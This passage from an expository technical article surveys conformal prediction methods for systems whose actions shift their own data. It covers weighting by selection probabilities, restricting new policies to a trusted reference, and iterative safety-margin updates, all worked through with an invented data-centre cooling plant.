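qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + (γ/pₜ)(errₜ − α) when the outcome is visible, and no change otherwise.

An outcome that had a one-in-ten chance of being observed counts ten times, which on average makes up for the nine that were not observed. The long-run guarantee can hold only on average over these random observations, because a bad threshold stays unchanged during a long stretch without observations.

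Zhao and colleagues tested this on share prices with a tenth of the outcomes visible. Coverage stayed close to its 90% target with small and medium step sizes, but large steps tended to produce very wide intervals. They also used it on a robot arm that learned to wipe away a drawn line. When its teacher switched from straight strokes to zigzags, the robot asked for help more often than a robot using an older measure of uncertainty.

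The probability pₜ must be known and greater than zero. If the fallback takes over after every flag, pₜ is zero on those days, and no weighting can correct for that. Suppose the operators of the invented plant ignore one flag in ten. Over 4000 days, they learn the outcome of about 22 flagged days, or two a year, but they also allow 1.9 failures that the fallback could have prevented. With the one missed failure included, the hall overheats nearly three times as often.

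A compromise is to delay the handover instead of cancelling it. After a randomly chosen flag, the learned controller could stay in charge until the hall reaches 23.5°C, the limit worked out earlier for a hall that warms by 0.1°C a minute. The delay shows whether the temperature kept rising, but not whether it would have passed 25°C, and it fails if the hall warms faster than expected.

The guarantee in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) also depends on randomness. The paper's problem is the reverse of the plant's, because the system receives the correct answer only for cases it hands to an expert. The system therefore consults the expert on randomly chosen cases, a share T^(−1/3) of the total T, and uses the answers to estimate how each candidate threshold would have performed. With six candidate thresholds and ten years of daily decisions, it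 would consult the expert on 6.5% of days, and its bound would allow average coverage to fall 24 percentage points below the chosen level.

In a test on unsafe requests to language models, Skalse and colleagues' method received the true answer in about 5% of cases, yet its prediction sets were only somewhat larger than those of adaptive conformal inference, which received every answer. But they assume that the sequence of cases is fixed in advance. That is reasonable for a stored set of requests but not for a cooling controller, because today's commands help determine tomorrow's temperatures.

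### Weighting cases by how the controller chose them

Some methods model the feedback explicitly. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) defines feedback covariate shift, in which a model trained on past data influences which inputs come next. The main example is protein design, and the paper also mentions self-driving software whose actions change what it later encounters. The method replaces exchangeability with the assumption that a given input produces the same distribution of outcomes, however that input was chosen.

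The weights are likelihood ratios, as in ordinary covariate shift, but here the new selection rule depends on the past data. To compute the weight for case i, the method therefore works out how the model would have chosen if it had been trained on the new case instead of case i. If the model is trained on separate data, the rule is fixed before calibration and the ordinary covariate-shift weights suffice.

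Fannjiang and colleagues chose fluorescent proteins with models trained on 96 to 384 examples. Their 90% intervals covered the true brightness close to 90% of the time, and at most 92.4%. Coverage was also on target in a second experiment, on virus shells for gene therapy. But at the most aggressive setting, more than 17% of the prediction sets were infinite, and so uninformative, because the algorithm had moved too far from its data.

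A controller makes such choices repeatedly, and each one changes the data for the next. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proves that suitable weights exist for any joint distribution with a probability density. The weight of a case is the probability that it came last, given all the cases but not their order. Computing the weights exactly requires knowing the density and summing it over every possible ordering.

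The calculation becomes manageable if outcomes depend only on inputs and the algorithm's selection probabilities are known, because the unknown part then cancels. Prinster and colleagues also shorten it by considering only the last few selections. In 70 steps of active learning, where a model picks which examples to have labelled, their method kept its target coverage on every dataset, while ordinary conformal prediction, the one-step method and adaptive conformal inference all lost coverage. Their method also kept its coverage in protein design, but it occasionally produced infinite intervals. Prinster and colleagues describe a "control-consistency dilemma", in which controlling a system changes it but statistical methods require it to stay the same.

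Applying these weights to whole days at the invented plant would be much harder. If the physics of the hall is unchanged, the weight of a past day is the product of 288 ratios, one for each command, comparing how likely the new and old controllers were to issue it. Suppose each ratio is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The usual formula then gives an effective sample size of about 11 for the 199 calibration days. If the ratios are 1.2 or 0.8, a single day can carry nearly all the weight.

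The ratios also require controllers that choose partly at random. If the old controller always issued the same command in a given state, its records contain no evidence about any other command in that state. The central assumption fails when a valve sticks, because the same command then cools the hall less than before.

### Limiting how far a new policy may depart

Instead of correcting the calibration for whatever the new policy does, an operator can restrict the policy to what the calibration supports. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a trusted reference policy π₀, whose risk is already acceptable, and an optimised policy π₁ that might do better. They combine the two as

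new probability of an action ∝ min(π₁, β π₀),

where β controls how far the result can depart from the reference. A very small β reproduces the reference and a very large one the optimised policy.

Suppose the invented plant picks a target temperature at random every midnight. With β = 2, the probabilities might be:

| Target for the day | Reference | Optimised | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22°C | 30% | 5% | 10% |
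| 23°C | 60% | 25% | 50% |
| 24°C | 10% | 70% | 40% |

To choose β, the software starts with a very small value and increases it in steps. At each step it reweights the losses recorded in the past to estimate the risk of the combined policy, and adds a worst-case loss for the day to come. It stops just before the total exceeds the limit α. For losses between 0 and 1 and a limit below one half, the resulting guarantee is

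expected loss ≤ α + (1 − α)ε,

where ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration case were different. With a 5% limit and an ε of 1%, the expected loss is at most 5.95%.

The method requires computable action probabilities, a reference policy that is actually safe, and an environment that changes only through the policy's influence. It makes no assumption about how the optimised policy was trained. The exact weights are again impractical to compute, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem doesn't strictly cover.

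In the active learning experiments on three datasets, the method kept the share of forbidden choices at its 20% limit, and the final model was sometimes more accurate than without the restriction. In a synthetic version of biological sequence design, over 80% of the unrestricted policy's proposals soon became infeasible. Moderate limits, above 60%, gave slightly better designs because the algorithm wasted fewer trials. None of the tests involved controlling a physical process. One dataset described a robot arm's motion, but the algorithm only chose rows from a table.

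The allowance for the new day limits how low a risk the method can certify, which matters when failures are rare. In the table above, the combined policy chooses 24°C four times as often as the reference does, so a new day can have a weight of 4, against a total of about 199 for the calibration days. Even if none of the calibration days overheated, the smallest daily risk the method could certify would be 4/203, or about 2%. That is higher than the invented plant's existing failure rate of one day in 200, or 0.5%.

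### Recalibrating with every update

A different approach bounds how strongly the surroundings can react. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues consider a car that plans its path with a safety margin around a pedestrian's predicted path. A smaller margin lets the car drive closer, which changes how the pedestrian walks and therefore the margin the car needs.

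They break the circle by working in episodes. The car drives many times with one plan, and conformal calibration gives the margin q that this plan required. The next margin adds an allowance for the change of plan:

new margin ≥ q + κ × |new margin − old margin|.

κ (kappa) limits how much the pedestrian's path can change per metre of change in the margin. When q is smaller than the old margin, the smallest solution for the new margin is (q + κ × old margin)/(1 + κ). For example, if the old margin was 2 metres, calibration gives a q of 1.2 metres, and κ is 0.25, then the new margin is 1.36 metres.

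Exchangeability has to hold only within an episode. Between episodes, the method relies on Lipschitz continuity, meaning a small change in the car's commands can cause only a proportionately small change in what the pedestrian does. The initial margin must also be safe. The update requires κ below 1, and the proof that the margins converge requires κ below 1/3.

In simulation, with 1000 runs per episode and a 90% target, the margin shrank to about 0.78 metres while coverage stayed on target. When the threshold was recalibrated without the allowance, coverage fell almost to zero in the early episodes. Coverage also ended up near zero with a threshold fixed at the start, because the pedestrian no longer behaved as in the calibration data. This is the clearest measurement here of how much policy-induced shift can weaken a conventional guarantee, although a simple formula determined the pedestrian's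 behaviour.

The guarantee holds with 95% confidence for each episode, so the chance that all of 20 episodes meet the target could be as low as 0.95^20, or 36%. With a 5% error level, calibration also needs about 600 runs before every update. At one run a day, that would take the invented plant 20 months, but its engineers may want to retrain every few months.

A flag that triggers a fallback fits the continuity assumption poorly. Two days with scores of 1.79°C and 1.81°C are almost identical until the PID controllers take over on one of them. The commands then differ abruptly, and so do their effects on anything connected to the plant.

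### Several learned controllers on one grid

Suppose ten halls like the invented one share a local electricity grid. When one hall hands control to its fallback PID controllers, it draws more power. If this disturbs the supply enough to affect the neighbours' fans, their temperatures will differ from the forecasts and their flags may go up too.

If each handover triggers k more on average, one initial flag leads to about 1/(1 − k) handovers in total, provided k is below 1 and there are many halls. The total is about two for k = 0.5 and five for k = 0.8. If k reaches 1, a single false alarm can spread through the whole group. If a hall calibrated its flag while its neighbours had none, its calibration data would include no days when handovers spread between halls.

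The methods above each lose an assumption here:

- Feedback weighting needs the same inputs to produce the same outcomes. When a neighbour retrains its controller, they no longer do, unless the operator includes the neighbour's commands and knows their probabilities.
- Conformal Policy Control needs a stable environment. Ten operators could each stay within their own limit while the combined change exceeds anything in their calibration data.
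- Iterative updates allow the surroundings to react, but only smoothly and by fixed rules. If the neighbours update too, the margin must also allow for their changes, and their handovers are abrupt.

None of these results covers several learned controllers that share a grid and all keep changing. The closest test is a second simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, in which a drone flew among five others with learned policies. The drone's safety margin shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five episodes, with coverage above 90%. But the other five never updated their policies, and κ was 0.6, too high for the convergence proof. The drones had also learned together to avoid collisions. Every method in the comparison, including recalibration without the allowance, kept the drone safe in all test runs, so the test provides little evidence about controllers that disturb one another.

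Two earlier guarantees still hold. The long-run bound of adaptive conformal inference applies to any sequence of scores, including one that ten interacting controllers produce, provided each hall still observes its errors, but it doesn't rule out all ten failing on the same afternoon. Manoharan's random sampling of possible line outages also remains valid wherever a trusted calculation can supply the answers.

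The halls could instead calibrate as a group, with all flags and fallbacks switched on, treating each day of the whole group as one case. The data would then include any chain of handovers. This restores the usual guarantee until someone changes a controller. But if the ten operators each retrain every 90 days, at evenly spaced times, some controller changes every nine days, so the group never collects the 19 ordinary days that a 5% limit on false alarms requires.
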